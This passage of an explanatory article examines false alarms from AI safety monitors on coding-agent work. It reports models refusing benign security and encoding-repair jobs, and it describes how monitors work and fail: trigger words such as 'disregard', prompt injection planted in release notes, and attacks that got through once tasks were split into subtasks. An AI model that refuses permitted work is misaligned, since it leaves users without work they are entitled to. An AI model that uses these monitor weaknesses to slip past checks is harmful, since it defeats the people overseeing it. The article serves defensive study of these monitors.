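# False alarms from AI safety monitors on legitimate agent work and on prompts written by models

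## What do safety monitors see when an agent does a job?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database. Companies that run agents use monitors, which are automated systems that read an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can flag, block or reroute them. They do this because some people try to use models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, strangers plant instructions in material that agents read, and agents sometimes delete or publish things that nobody asked them to touch. A monitor can also flag legitimate work, an error called a false positive or false alarm. If this happens in the middle of a job, the job may stall, fail or pass to a weaker model.

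Agents now write much of the text that monitors read, including commands, structured requests and reports. An agent that splits up a job and starts other agents to do parts of it is called an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are subagents. The instruction an orchestrator writes for a subagent is a model-written prompt. Most of the examples below concern two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because both companies have described their monitors in some detail.

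### One job from start to end

Suppose a developer opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the code for a small web shop. She types, "Update this project's dependencies and check it for security problems." Dependencies are the outside software packages that a project relies on.

Before the agent reads her sentence, its context (the text the model works from) already contains a system prompt, where the agent's developer sets out how the agent should behave. It also contains descriptions of the available tools, written by whoever built each tool, and often a file of project conventions that the team keeps with the code. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session with illustrative numbers, puts the system prompt at 4,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). In total, about 7,850 tokens load before the user types a request, which takes 45.

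The agent then reads the file that lists the dependencies, runs a command to find outdated ones, fetches release notes from the web, edits the list, installs the new versions and runs the tests. Each step is a tool call, which the model writes and a program executes, and each returns a tool output. Some outputs are generated by software, like a test runner's count of passes. Others, like the release notes, were written by strangers. The outputs soon become longer than everything the user said. In Anthropic's simulated session, the first four file reads add 6,900 tokens, about 150 times the length of the request.

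For the security check, the agent starts a subagent and writes it an instruction such as "Audit the server code in src/ for exploitable vulnerabilities. For each, give the file, the line and the input an attacker would send. Return JSON only." The developer asked only for a security check. The agent added the words "exploitable" and "attacker" and the request for a working input.

A Claude Code subagent normally starts with a fresh context, and the instruction is the only content the orchestrator passes to it, according to Anthropic's guide to subagents. (The exception is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far.) The subagent in the simulated session also loads its own system prompt, tool descriptions and a copy of the project conventions, but not the user's original sentence. It reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report to the orchestrator.

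| Text | Who wrote it | In this job |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's developer | General rules for running commands and editing files |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever built the tool, sometimes a third party | What the shell tool does and which inputs it takes |
| User message | The user | The one-sentence request |
| Tool calls | The orchestrator or the subagent | The install command |
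| Tool outputs | Programs, and the authors of whatever the programs fetch | Test results, release notes |
| Delegated instruction | The orchestrator | "Audit the server code…" |
| Final report | The subagent | A list of findings in JSON |

### Three kinds of monitor on the path

A **content classifier** decides whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted subject, such as cyberattack or biological harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that check both the user's requests and the main model's output during an interaction. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) says that automated checks ran on every request when Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, and lists three blocked areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking.

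A flag from a content classifier can end the response or trigger a fallback, which hands the request to another, usually less capable, model. Users of Fable 5 can turn off automatic switching. According to Anthropic's help pages, a blocked request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to another model. OpenAI similarly offers users a retry on a less capable model when GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards interfere with their requests.

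In the invented job, such a classifier should allow the dependency update but might block the subagent's audit. Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. Patching, debugging and fixing already identified flaws count as benign. Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find counts as "low-risk dual use", meaning work that tends towards defence but could help an attacker. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks a large fraction. Searching for flaws that other widely available models cannot find counts as high-risk, and the classifiers are meant to block it. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the orchestrator's wording probably matters.

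An **injection detector** screens text entering the agent's context for prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In the web-shop job, a package's maintainer could add a line to the release notes telling coding agents to upload the project's passwords. Liu (2026) evaluated fifteen detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* and describes the usual arrangement, in which a small classifier reads every tool output before it enters the context. If the classifier flags an output, the deployment either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. If a false alarm caused the test results to be dropped, the agent could not tell whether the update had worked.

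According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the detector in Claude Code leaves a suspicious output in place and adds a warning that the agent should treat it with caution. Detectors can also examine the tools themselves, because an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates one such detector.

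A **permission classifier** decides, before an action runs, whether the user authorised it and whether it is safe, in place of a person clicking "approve". It is the core of Claude Code's "auto mode", which became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier reads the user's messages, the project conventions, and the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups. Claude Code withholds tool outputs so that text planted in them cannot influence the decision. It also removes the agent's own prose, because Anthropic worried that an agent could persuade the classifier to approve an action. The classifier does not check ordinary edits inside the project folder.

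When this classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, if one is available.

Codex applies its check more narrowly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, the enclosed area in which Codex may act freely. OpenAI says the reviewer gets the planned action and recent context, and may approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

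Claude Code's permission classifier, by default, allows an agent to install dependencies that the project already declares and to review security-related code as part of its task. It blocks downloading a script from the web and running it immediately, which is how some security scanners are installed. The web-shop audit itself should therefore pass. A content classifier might still stop it, because it assesses the subject of the work rather than whether the user authorized it.

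The delegated instruction is part of a tool call in the orchestrator's session, but it takes the place of a user's message in the subagent's session. This makes the task look fully authorised there, so Claude Code also checks the instruction at delegation. A content classifier that reads only the subagent's session has the opposite problem, because that session contains the request for exploitable flaws but not the developer's milder sentence. Some safeguards may use context from more than one session. OpenAI says it improved how the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model handle context across conversations.

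Some monitoring also happens outside the individual job. OpenAI lists offline detection among its layers of defence, and its developer guide for Astra mentions systems that watch for misaligned behaviour asynchronously and raise alerts. Such monitoring comes too late to stop a single command, but it can lead to a customer losing access to a model. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily suspend access if suspicious traffic exceeds a certain threshold. A customer that does not label its end users with separate identifiers may lose access for its whole organisation. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

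### A monitor's flag and a model's refusal

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, so an agent can refuse a job even when no monitor has flagged it. To the user, this looks much like a monitor's intervention, but software can sometimes tell them apart. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention arrives with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber", whereas a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. Neither registers as a technical error, so a team that watches only its error rate will miss both.

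A post on Google's developer forum, *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, shows how easily people can mistake a model's own refusal for a block by a safety filter. The user was building a website with Antigravity, Google's coding agent, and asked the main agent to have a subagent look for bugs, edge cases and security issues in the site's static code. The subagent quit at once, writing that its safety guidelines forbade it from finding or analysing vulnerabilities on "concrete targets". The user blamed an overly strict safety filter.

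That diagnosis may be wrong. A first-person sentence about "my safety guidelines" reads like a refusal the model wrote itself, perhaps because of its training or its system prompt. A filter may still have been behind it, and the post contains no log that would settle the question. The post also leaves out the main agent's instruction, which may have been blunter than the user's own request. This is one person's account of one incident, so it does not show how often such refusals happen. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because adjusting a classifier will not change the behaviour of a model that has learned to decline.

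### Counting the errors

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of benign items it flags. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Many monitors score each item and flag those that score above a threshold.

The tool detector mentioned above gives a worked case. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* reports results on 503 tools, and with the language model Qwen3-8B inside the detector the published rates correspond to these counts:

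| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools with an injection | 349 | 28 | 377 |
| Harmless tools | 12 | 114 | 126 |

The method flagged 12 of the 126 harmless tools, a false positive rate of 9.5%, and missed 28 of the 377 tools that contained an injection, a false negative rate of 7.4%. Of the 361 tools it flagged, 349 contained an injection, a precision of about 97%. With a different model, Phi-4, it missed fewer injections (3.7%) but flagged 39 of the 126 harmless tools (31%).

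That 97% precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because three quarters of the tools in this test were malicious. If only one tool in a thousand were malicious, 100,000 tools would include 100 bad ones. At the same error rates, the Qwen3-8B version would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 9,500 of the 99,900 good ones, so its precision would be roughly 1%. Most agent work is benign, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows what share of the test items were malicious.

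Raising a threshold normally cuts false positives and adds false negatives. The detectors in Liu's study use a default threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Liu's running example, detectors not designed for agent inputs catch many injections at that setting but raise false alarms on a fifth of benign tool outputs. A threshold high enough to hold false alarms to 1% lets nearly every injection through. Some mistakes can't be fixed by changing the threshold, such as the score of 1.00 that the detector PIGuard gave to a banking tool's message "Password updated."

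Claude Code's permission classifier makes a similar trade-off without changing a numerical threshold. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, a quick first stage, which Anthropic instructed to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of benign actions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, and cut this to 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52.

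OpenAI's snapshot had 7 denials in 720 reviews, about 1%, or 0.07% of all 10,000 actions. These percentages are not false positive rates, because some of the denials were presumably right. Someone would have to judge each denial to find out how many.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Whether an alarm is false also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses "false positive" in two senses. In one passage, the term means that a classifier fired on content outside its intended scope. Later, it covers very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, the band of probably benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

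A content classifier might stop the web-shop agent from installing an update because the release notes mention a serious flaw that the update repairs. The policy did not intend that block, and a more accurate classifier would avoid it. The classifier might also stop the subagent's audit. Anthropic's policy provides for blocking many such requests, so the classifier is working as intended, even though the developer is left without an audit. Following the policy more accurately would not help her. Anthropic would have to narrow the margin or give people with a legitimate need another way to get access.

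Published error rates depend on this choice. A company that labels its test cases by its own policy may count the blocked audit as a correct detection, while the developer would count it as a false alarm. The false positive rate as defined above matches the developer's view, because it includes every benign item that a monitor flags, whether or not anyone meant to block it. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a block was intended or a mistake. Even for work on its benign list, such as patching, Anthropic says that any blocks are likely to be false positives "as part of the safety margin".

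## Why do prompts written by a model set off content classifiers?

A content classifier scores the whole request, but the user of a coding agent types very little of it. A language model keeps nothing in memory between requests, so the agent's software resends the full context at each step, from the system prompt to the latest tool output. In the simulated Claude Code session described earlier, the user's 45 tokens made up about 0.6% of the first request.

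According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user did not type can cause a block. The refusal includes a policy category and a short explanation. In the sample response in Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, the explanation is one sentence stating that the request could enable cyber harm, and it doesn't identify a passage. A user who sees this will probably reread the last thing she typed, which may have nothing to do with the block.

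Text from earlier in the conversation can also set off a classifier. Anthropic warns that if a user switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback, the original request may trigger the same safeguard again because it is still part of the conversation. A sentence that an agent wrote ten steps ago could presumably do the same.

### Text sent with every request

Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed the best-known report of this problem on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes from his report. Famulare wrote that in Claude Code the classifier switched "essentially every session" on his account to the less capable Opus 4.8 on the first turn. In one session, he said, he had typed only "hello!" and the context contained no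 repository content, tool calls or file reads.

Most of the remaining text was what Claude Code sends at the start of any session. According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells automated code review, Famulare documented six consecutive sessions and concluded that the classifier was scoring the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the names of his MCP servers. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.) One server, IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections, supplies health statistics, but a biology classifier might well react to the word "disease" in its name. Hyrax says he typed only "hello" in each of the six sessions, while the passage that Claburn quotes mentions only one such session.

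His observations make it very unlikely that his own message or his project files caused the blocks, but they don't identify which part of the remaining text did. He could have disconnected the disease-related servers and typed "hello" again to see whether the block disappeared, but neither report describes him doing this. Something else specific to his account, such as saved memory, could also have been responsible. The role of the server names is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

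Another test from around the same time supports it indirectly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes sending 120 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. So Claude Code's standard text did not set off the classifier by itself, at least in that configuration. If text sent at the start caused Famulare's blocks, something particular to his setup probably contributed. The comparison is loose, because the test ran each question as a separate scripted command instead of in an interactive session, and Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

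An Anthropic spokesperson told Claburn's publication, The Register, that the company had made the safeguards too strict. The statement, as reported, did not address Famulare's diagnosis. Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards in August 2026, so the same server names might now pass.

Fixed text can also affect the agent's model directly. In *Regression*, a post on the forum Hacker News, a user of Anthropic's hosted agents complained that the service added an instruction to check for malware to every file the agent read. Claude checked, found no malware, interpreted the instruction as a ban on writing any code, and quit. The model itself refused, and no classifier seems to have been involved, but here too the job stopped because of text the user had not written.

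### Instructions that agents write for other agents

A classifier may assess a delegated instruction without access to the user's original request. In June 2026, a user called cxmplex described a possible example in *Provider Error*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor.

Chats with Fable 5 kept stopping with a generic "provider error". At first the failures seemed to depend on the thinking effort setting, because a chat that failed at the maximum would continue at the next level down. According to a forum reply, Cursor had an open bug report and the problem looked intermittent. But one prompt failed all day, even in new chats, each time after a few minutes. cxmplex, who works on trusted computing, a branch of computer security, began to wonder whether a safeguard was stopping the chats without displaying its message.

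Claude had written the prompt that kept failing, which Fable 5 would normally have run in a parallel agent (a subagent working alongside others). After noticing that parallel agents failed, cxmplex asked Claude for the prompt to test it separately. cxmplex later returned to the original chat and asked Claude to rewrite the prompt in a more neutral tone. That request brought up a security notice that cxmplex had not seen before, with an offer to use Opus instead. On rereading the prompt, cxmplex could "absolutely see why" it might trigger the filters.

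Nobody in the thread confirmed what caused the earlier failures. The repeated failure of one particular prompt and the later security notice are consistent with a safeguard. The different error message, the known bug and the effect of the thinking setting suggest an ordinary technical fault. Each explanation could be true of different failures. Cursor might also have been displaying a classifier's refusal as a provider error, which cxmplex suspected by the end.

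Even the confirmed flag is hard to interpret. The request for a rewrite came in a chat that already contained the prompt and the work leading up to it, and the classifier could have reacted to any of this. Claude had apparently written the prompt in that chat without triggering a notice. Perhaps the request for neutral wording triggered the flag, since someone trying to get a harmful prompt past a filter might ask for the same thing. The thread doesn't include the prompt, so outsiders can't test it.

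Another Cursor user reported a similar puzzle in *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*. The user had asked Opus 4.7 to find and repair files with the wrong text encoding. The model found more than 160, labelled them "CRITICAL" to fix, and had just started repairing them when Anthropic's usage-policy check blocked the request. The label may have contributed, since in security reports "critical" describes the most serious vulnerabilities, but something in the files could equally have caused the block.

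### A "reasoning" field in the output format

If the orchestrator in the web-shop job had ended its instruction with "Return JSON with the fields reasoning, file, line and input," the word "reasoning" could have brought the request under a restriction unrelated to security. Anthropic calls this category "reasoning_extraction" and defines it as requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response text.

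In June 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gave developers that definition but no examples. Anthropic has since added a list of common triggers, which include telling the model to work in a scratchpad first, requiring a field named "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace" in its JSON output or tool inputs, and having it keep a running log of its thoughts. The wording can be in a system prompt, a tool description or a skill, which is a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Users of the finished application may never see any of these.

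Developers use such fields because models often do better on problems with several steps if they write out the steps before the answer. When a program has to read the output, the developer gives the steps their own "reasoning" field and puts it before the "verdict" field. A model writes its output from start to end, so a verdict can't benefit from reasoning that comes after it. Teams also keep the field as a record, for instance to find out why an automated grader failed a student's essay. Newer models do much of this thinking in a separate block before they answer, so many pipelines may no longer need the field. But many existing prompts and code samples contain one, so an orchestrator that designs an output format for a subagent will probably include it now and then, though how often is unknown.

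The rule protects against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced large amounts of training data for reasoning models. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A competitor with enough of this reasoning can train a model to imitate how Claude works through a problem as well as its conclusions.

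A single request contains little evidence of such a campaign. Anthropic gives an approximate example of the prompts it saw, which asks for data analysis "supported by complete and transparent reasoning", and acknowledges that it may seem benign on its own. An attack becomes apparent when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same capability. A legitimate pipeline also sends one template thousands of times, though normally from one customer's account. A classifier that receives only one request has to rely on wording that attackers and legitimate customers both use. Anthropic has other defences, including tools that detect coordinated accounts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes another, which stops many customers from editing the context around the model's thinking blocks mid-conversation, though Anthropic acknowledges that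 such edits also have legitimate uses.

Anthropic charges customers for reasoning-extraction refusals even when they arrive before any output. It says these charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it applies them only to the three categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. Of the five categories it lists, reasoning extraction is the only one whose description doesn't warn that benign work can trigger it. The classifier may in fact produce few false positives. But the policy covers requests for written-out reasoning whatever their purpose, so Anthropic may not count a blocked essay grader as a false positive.

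This kind of block is easy to fix once the developer has found the wording that triggered it. Anthropic suggests asking the model to explain its answer briefly, give its evidence or summarise what it did. Developers can also read the summarised thinking that the API provides separately. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so software that relies on its default fallback will get the refusal.

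### Which features of the text matter?

Text that no user typed reaches a classifier by these three routes, but that doesn't establish whether model-written text is more likely to be flagged than a person's request for the same work. People who run agents suggest that it might be, because it is full of technical terms, omits the purpose of the job, consists of blunt commands, and has no reliable marker showing that a model wrote it.

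Technical vocabulary is the explanation with the best evidence. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, entered 500 ordinary health questions into Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June 2026, the same days on which Famulare and others were complaining. Fallback varied with wording, and 90% of questions containing "cancer" and 95% of those containing "survive" went to the fallback model. This effect did not depend on a model having written the prompt. The type of question also mattered, because questions about a patient's outlook triggered fallback 63% of the time and questions about treatment never did.

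The cyber classifier behaved differently in the MMLU test, where it blocked none of 15 questions on computer security. Security terms in an exam question were evidently not enough to trigger a block. They may be more likely to trigger one in a request to do something, which is what an orchestrator writes.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied requests of that practical kind. Its 2,390 prompts came from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The study measured how often three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused or gave evasive answers.

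| Wording of the prompt | Share refused |
|---|---|
| No security keywords | 11.2% |
| Keywords such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| No statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| Statement such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Keywords, without authorisation | 28.7% |
| Keywords and authorisation together | 50.0% |

The models refused prompts with security keywords 2.72 times as often as prompts without them. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they sorted real prompts by keyword instead of writing matched pairs, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. Their attempts to predict refusals also suggest that the models do more than match keywords. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from keywords and authorisation statements alone scored 0.57. Predictions from embeddings, which are lists of numbers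 that represent the meaning of the whole prompt, scored 0.83. A prompt close in meaning to an attack may therefore be refused even if its author avoids the obvious words.

These were refusals by the models themselves, and a separately trained classifier may behave differently. Some classifiers are more likely to flag a prompt that has more suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while some other guards flagged none.

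Vocabulary has been shown to affect flags, at least for Fable 5's biology classifier in June 2026. Models plausibly use more of this vocabulary than people do when they describe the same job, but this hasn't been shown. The web-shop orchestrator that turned "security problems" into "exploitable vulnerabilities" is an invented example, and the sources above contain no count of how often real orchestrators do this.

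One plausible cause is that prompts written by a model lose context about their purpose, but the evidence is mixed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guardrails (safety classifiers) on 1,569 safe queries and found that adding benign Wikipedia documents reduced false positives. The same documents also made the guardrails miss more unsafe content. The guardrails seem to have become more likely to label anything "safe" when most of the text was bland, rather than better at recognizing its purpose.

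Stating the purpose outright may even make refusals more likely. In Campbell and colleagues' data, prompts that claimed authorisation were refused more often, possibly because people trying to trick a model often make such claims. When the researchers reworded prompts to remove the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance if they reran only the prompts that the models had refused the first time, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Still, the data give no reason to expect that having an orchestrator add "this is an authorised audit" to every instruction would help.

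Missing context can also hide harm. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) took tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had earlier handled safely and split them into subtasks. Attacks succeeded in 27.9% of cases when the model got the original instruction again, and in 79.1% when it got the subtasks. In one example, Sonnet recognised a phishing email when given the whole task, but downloaded and ran the attached script when given the steps one by one. Delegation removes the clues in the original request. Losing reassuring clues should lead to more false alarms, while losing worrying ones makes the subtask more likely to get through.

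No one has tested whether an imperative style causes content classifiers to flag prompts. The idea probably comes from prompt-injection defences, where it has some support. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), most false positives came from legitimate content with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation describing system commands. But an injection defence looks for commands in text that should contain only data, whereas a content classifier examines requests, which people normally phrase as commands too. The MMLU test is another reason to doubt the idea, because every question came with an order to reply with "ONLY the letter", and all 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics passed.

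Prompts carry no reliable mark of who wrote them, because an attacker could also add any label saying that a model wrote an instruction. The effect of this on content classifiers is also untested. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked ten language models to judge actions and code while changing only the apparent author. The models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, as if they had produced it, than when it appeared in a user's turn. In one setting they became five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection. Telling a model that it had written the text had little effect.

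A monitor of this kind might therefore judge a delegated instruction more strictly in the subagent's session, where it sits in the user's turn, than in the orchestrator's session. This extrapolates from code review to content classifiers. The stricter judgement may also be the right one. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, ratings of code in a user's turn scored 0.99 at separating working patches from broken ones, against 0.89 to 0.92 when the model appeared to be rating its own work. Marking authorship more clearly could make monitors more lenient and less accurate.

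Training data might also matter. *Backprompting* (2025), on guardrails for health advice, points out that developers typically tune guardrails on human-curated text, although the guardrails are then used on machine-generated text. The unfamiliar style could cause errors. Developers can avoid this mismatch. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the developers of an agent guardrail had 74 open models write pairs of risky and benign examples that share surface features, so a machine-like style alone should not make that guardrail more likely to flag text. Detectors also don't always perform worse on machine-written text. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), hate-speech detectors did much worse on human-written samples than on model-written ones, although the two sets contained different texts.

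### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare how often a content classifier flags model-written and human-written versions of the same task. Without one, nobody can say whether model authorship itself raises the risk of a flag or whether agents just do a lot of work in the areas that classifiers target.

The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers would collect at least a few hundred benign jobs, some in sensitive fields, and ask people who do such work to write an instruction for each. An orchestrator would write its own from the same background material. Delegation often changes the content of a request as well as its style, as when the web-shop agent asked for the input an attacker would send, so the researchers would also need a third version, in which a model rewords the human instruction without adding or dropping anything. Comparing the human version with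 the orchestrator's would measure the full effect of delegation, and comparing it with the reworded one would isolate the effect of style.

They would then send every version to the same classifier, in random order and within a short period, with the same system prompt and no tools connected. To separate the causes, they could add a sentence stating the purpose to half of the prompts and replace technical terms with plain ones in half. They would record the classifier's category separately from any refusal by the model. They would also test a matching set of harmful jobs to see whether a version that avoids false alarms lets more misuse through.

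The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two versions get different verdicts. If the classifier flags only the model's version in 3% of pairs and only the human version in 1%, about 800 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Checking Famulare's explanation would take far less work. It would need a few dozen sessions that begin with "hello", half of them with the disease-related servers disconnected. Because Anthropic has changed the biology classifier since June, a clean result now would not show for certain what happened then.

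## Why do prompt-injection detectors flag harmless tool outputs?

An injection detector looks for text meant to direct the agent, so it can raise a false alarm on text about any subject, even a program-generated line. Its input usually doesn't include the user's request. Developers tend to use small models as detectors because the agent has to wait for every result. In *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), detectors built on DeBERTa, a compact language model, took about 15 milliseconds per input, while GPT-4o took almost eight seconds.

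### How a detector scores text

To build a detector, developers collect thousands of texts labeled "attack" or "benign" and train a model to predict the labels. If a word or layout occurs mostly in the attacks, the model can predict the labels well by relying on that feature instead of working out what a text is for. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it causes the detector to flag some harmless texts that have the same feature.

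It is easiest to see in a detector that only adds up words. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained one as a baseline. It computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where each x measures how prominent a certain word or two-word phrase is in the text, each w is the weight that training gave it, and b is a constant. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives 0.95. Words with large weights include "tool" (5.9), "internal" (5.8), "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1) and "instructions" (4.5). "Disregard" is a sensible warning sign, but "tool" and "system" are everyday words in the text that surrounds an agent. This detector gave a score of 0.85 to someone who wanted help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

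Most current detectors are neural networks, which interpret each word in its context, but they can still make this kind of mistake. Li and Liu gave ProtectAI v2, a widely used open detector, the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" It put most of its attention (the weight a network gives to each part of its input) on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. Attention is only a rough guide to why a network reached a decision, so tests that change the words are needed to check whether "ignore" caused the error.

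### Trigger words

Li and Liu named the error "over-defense" and built a test for it called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of ordinary requests, and kept those that ranked much higher in the attacks. After GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers filtered the list, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the words. People then checked the sentences, so any flag is a false positive.

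Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the harmless sentences containing trigger words, ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%, and LakeraGuard, a commercial product, flagged 12%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged almost none, but it caught only 28% of real attacks. ProtectAI v2's rate rose from 24% on sentences with one trigger word to 54% on those with three. Some newer general-purpose guards flag far fewer. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% of the sentences with three trigger words and none of those with two.

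NotInject has no matching sentences without the trigger words, so these rates alone don't prove that the words cause the false alarms. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, deleted the trigger words from the hardest 113 sentences and ran the detectors again. ProtectAI v2's false positive rate fell from 54% to 24%, so the trigger words explain more than half of its errors on these sentences. The rate for Prompt Guard 2, the newer version of Meta's detector, fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. A detector from the company deepset flagged 88% of the sentences with the trigger words and 87% without them, so the words explain almost none of its errors.

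Models can also learn to use a text's position as a shortcut for spotting attacks. The same researchers tested StruQ, which trains the agent's own model to resist injected instructions instead of adding a separate detector. When they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model trained this way refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Attacks in the training data often come at the end of a text, which is also where an agent's newest tool output sits. Part of the gap between the two rates may be intended, because StruQ teaches a model to ignore instructions that appear after the real request.

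A detector can learn to recognise where its training texts came from. If every text in one collection is an attack, recognising the collection is enough to get the label right. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes classifiers trained on the internal activity of language models, using 18 collections of attacks and ordinary text. The classifiers scored 8 to 16.5 points lower on collections absent from training than in the usual kind of test, on a standard measure of accuracy where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The paper reports that between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts specific to certain collections.

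Li and Liu tried to remove the word shortcuts from their own detector, InjecGuard. They ran every token in the vocabulary through it, collected the ones it flagged as attacks on their own, and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using them. After retraining on these sentences, InjecGuard flagged 13% of NotInject and caught 77% of attacks. What appears to be the same detector, renamed PIGuard, did much worse in a later test on the outputs of agents' tools.

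### Fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs

That test is the October 2026 study by Liu of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), a different person from the Liu who co-wrote *InjecGuard*. The study counts InjecGuard and PIGuard as one detector because they gave identical scores on every input.

To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, and got them from two public benchmarks that supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. AgentDojo simulates email, travel booking, banking and workplace chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct calls in a clean environment, without any language model, and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from τ-bench's 675 tasks, all harmless because nobody had planted an attack.

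For the attacks, Liu planted malicious text in the environment, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. Liu had first tried searching outputs for the planted text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long text when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as benign. In τ-bench, Liu put the attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. The study also used 7,504 ordinary passages from emails, web pages and READMEs (the introductory files of software projects), as well as BIPIA, an older benchmark with attacks inside emails, tables and code questions.

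The table gives results for four of the detectors, with AgentDojo first and τ-bench second in each cell. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs, so the task rate is higher than the output rate.

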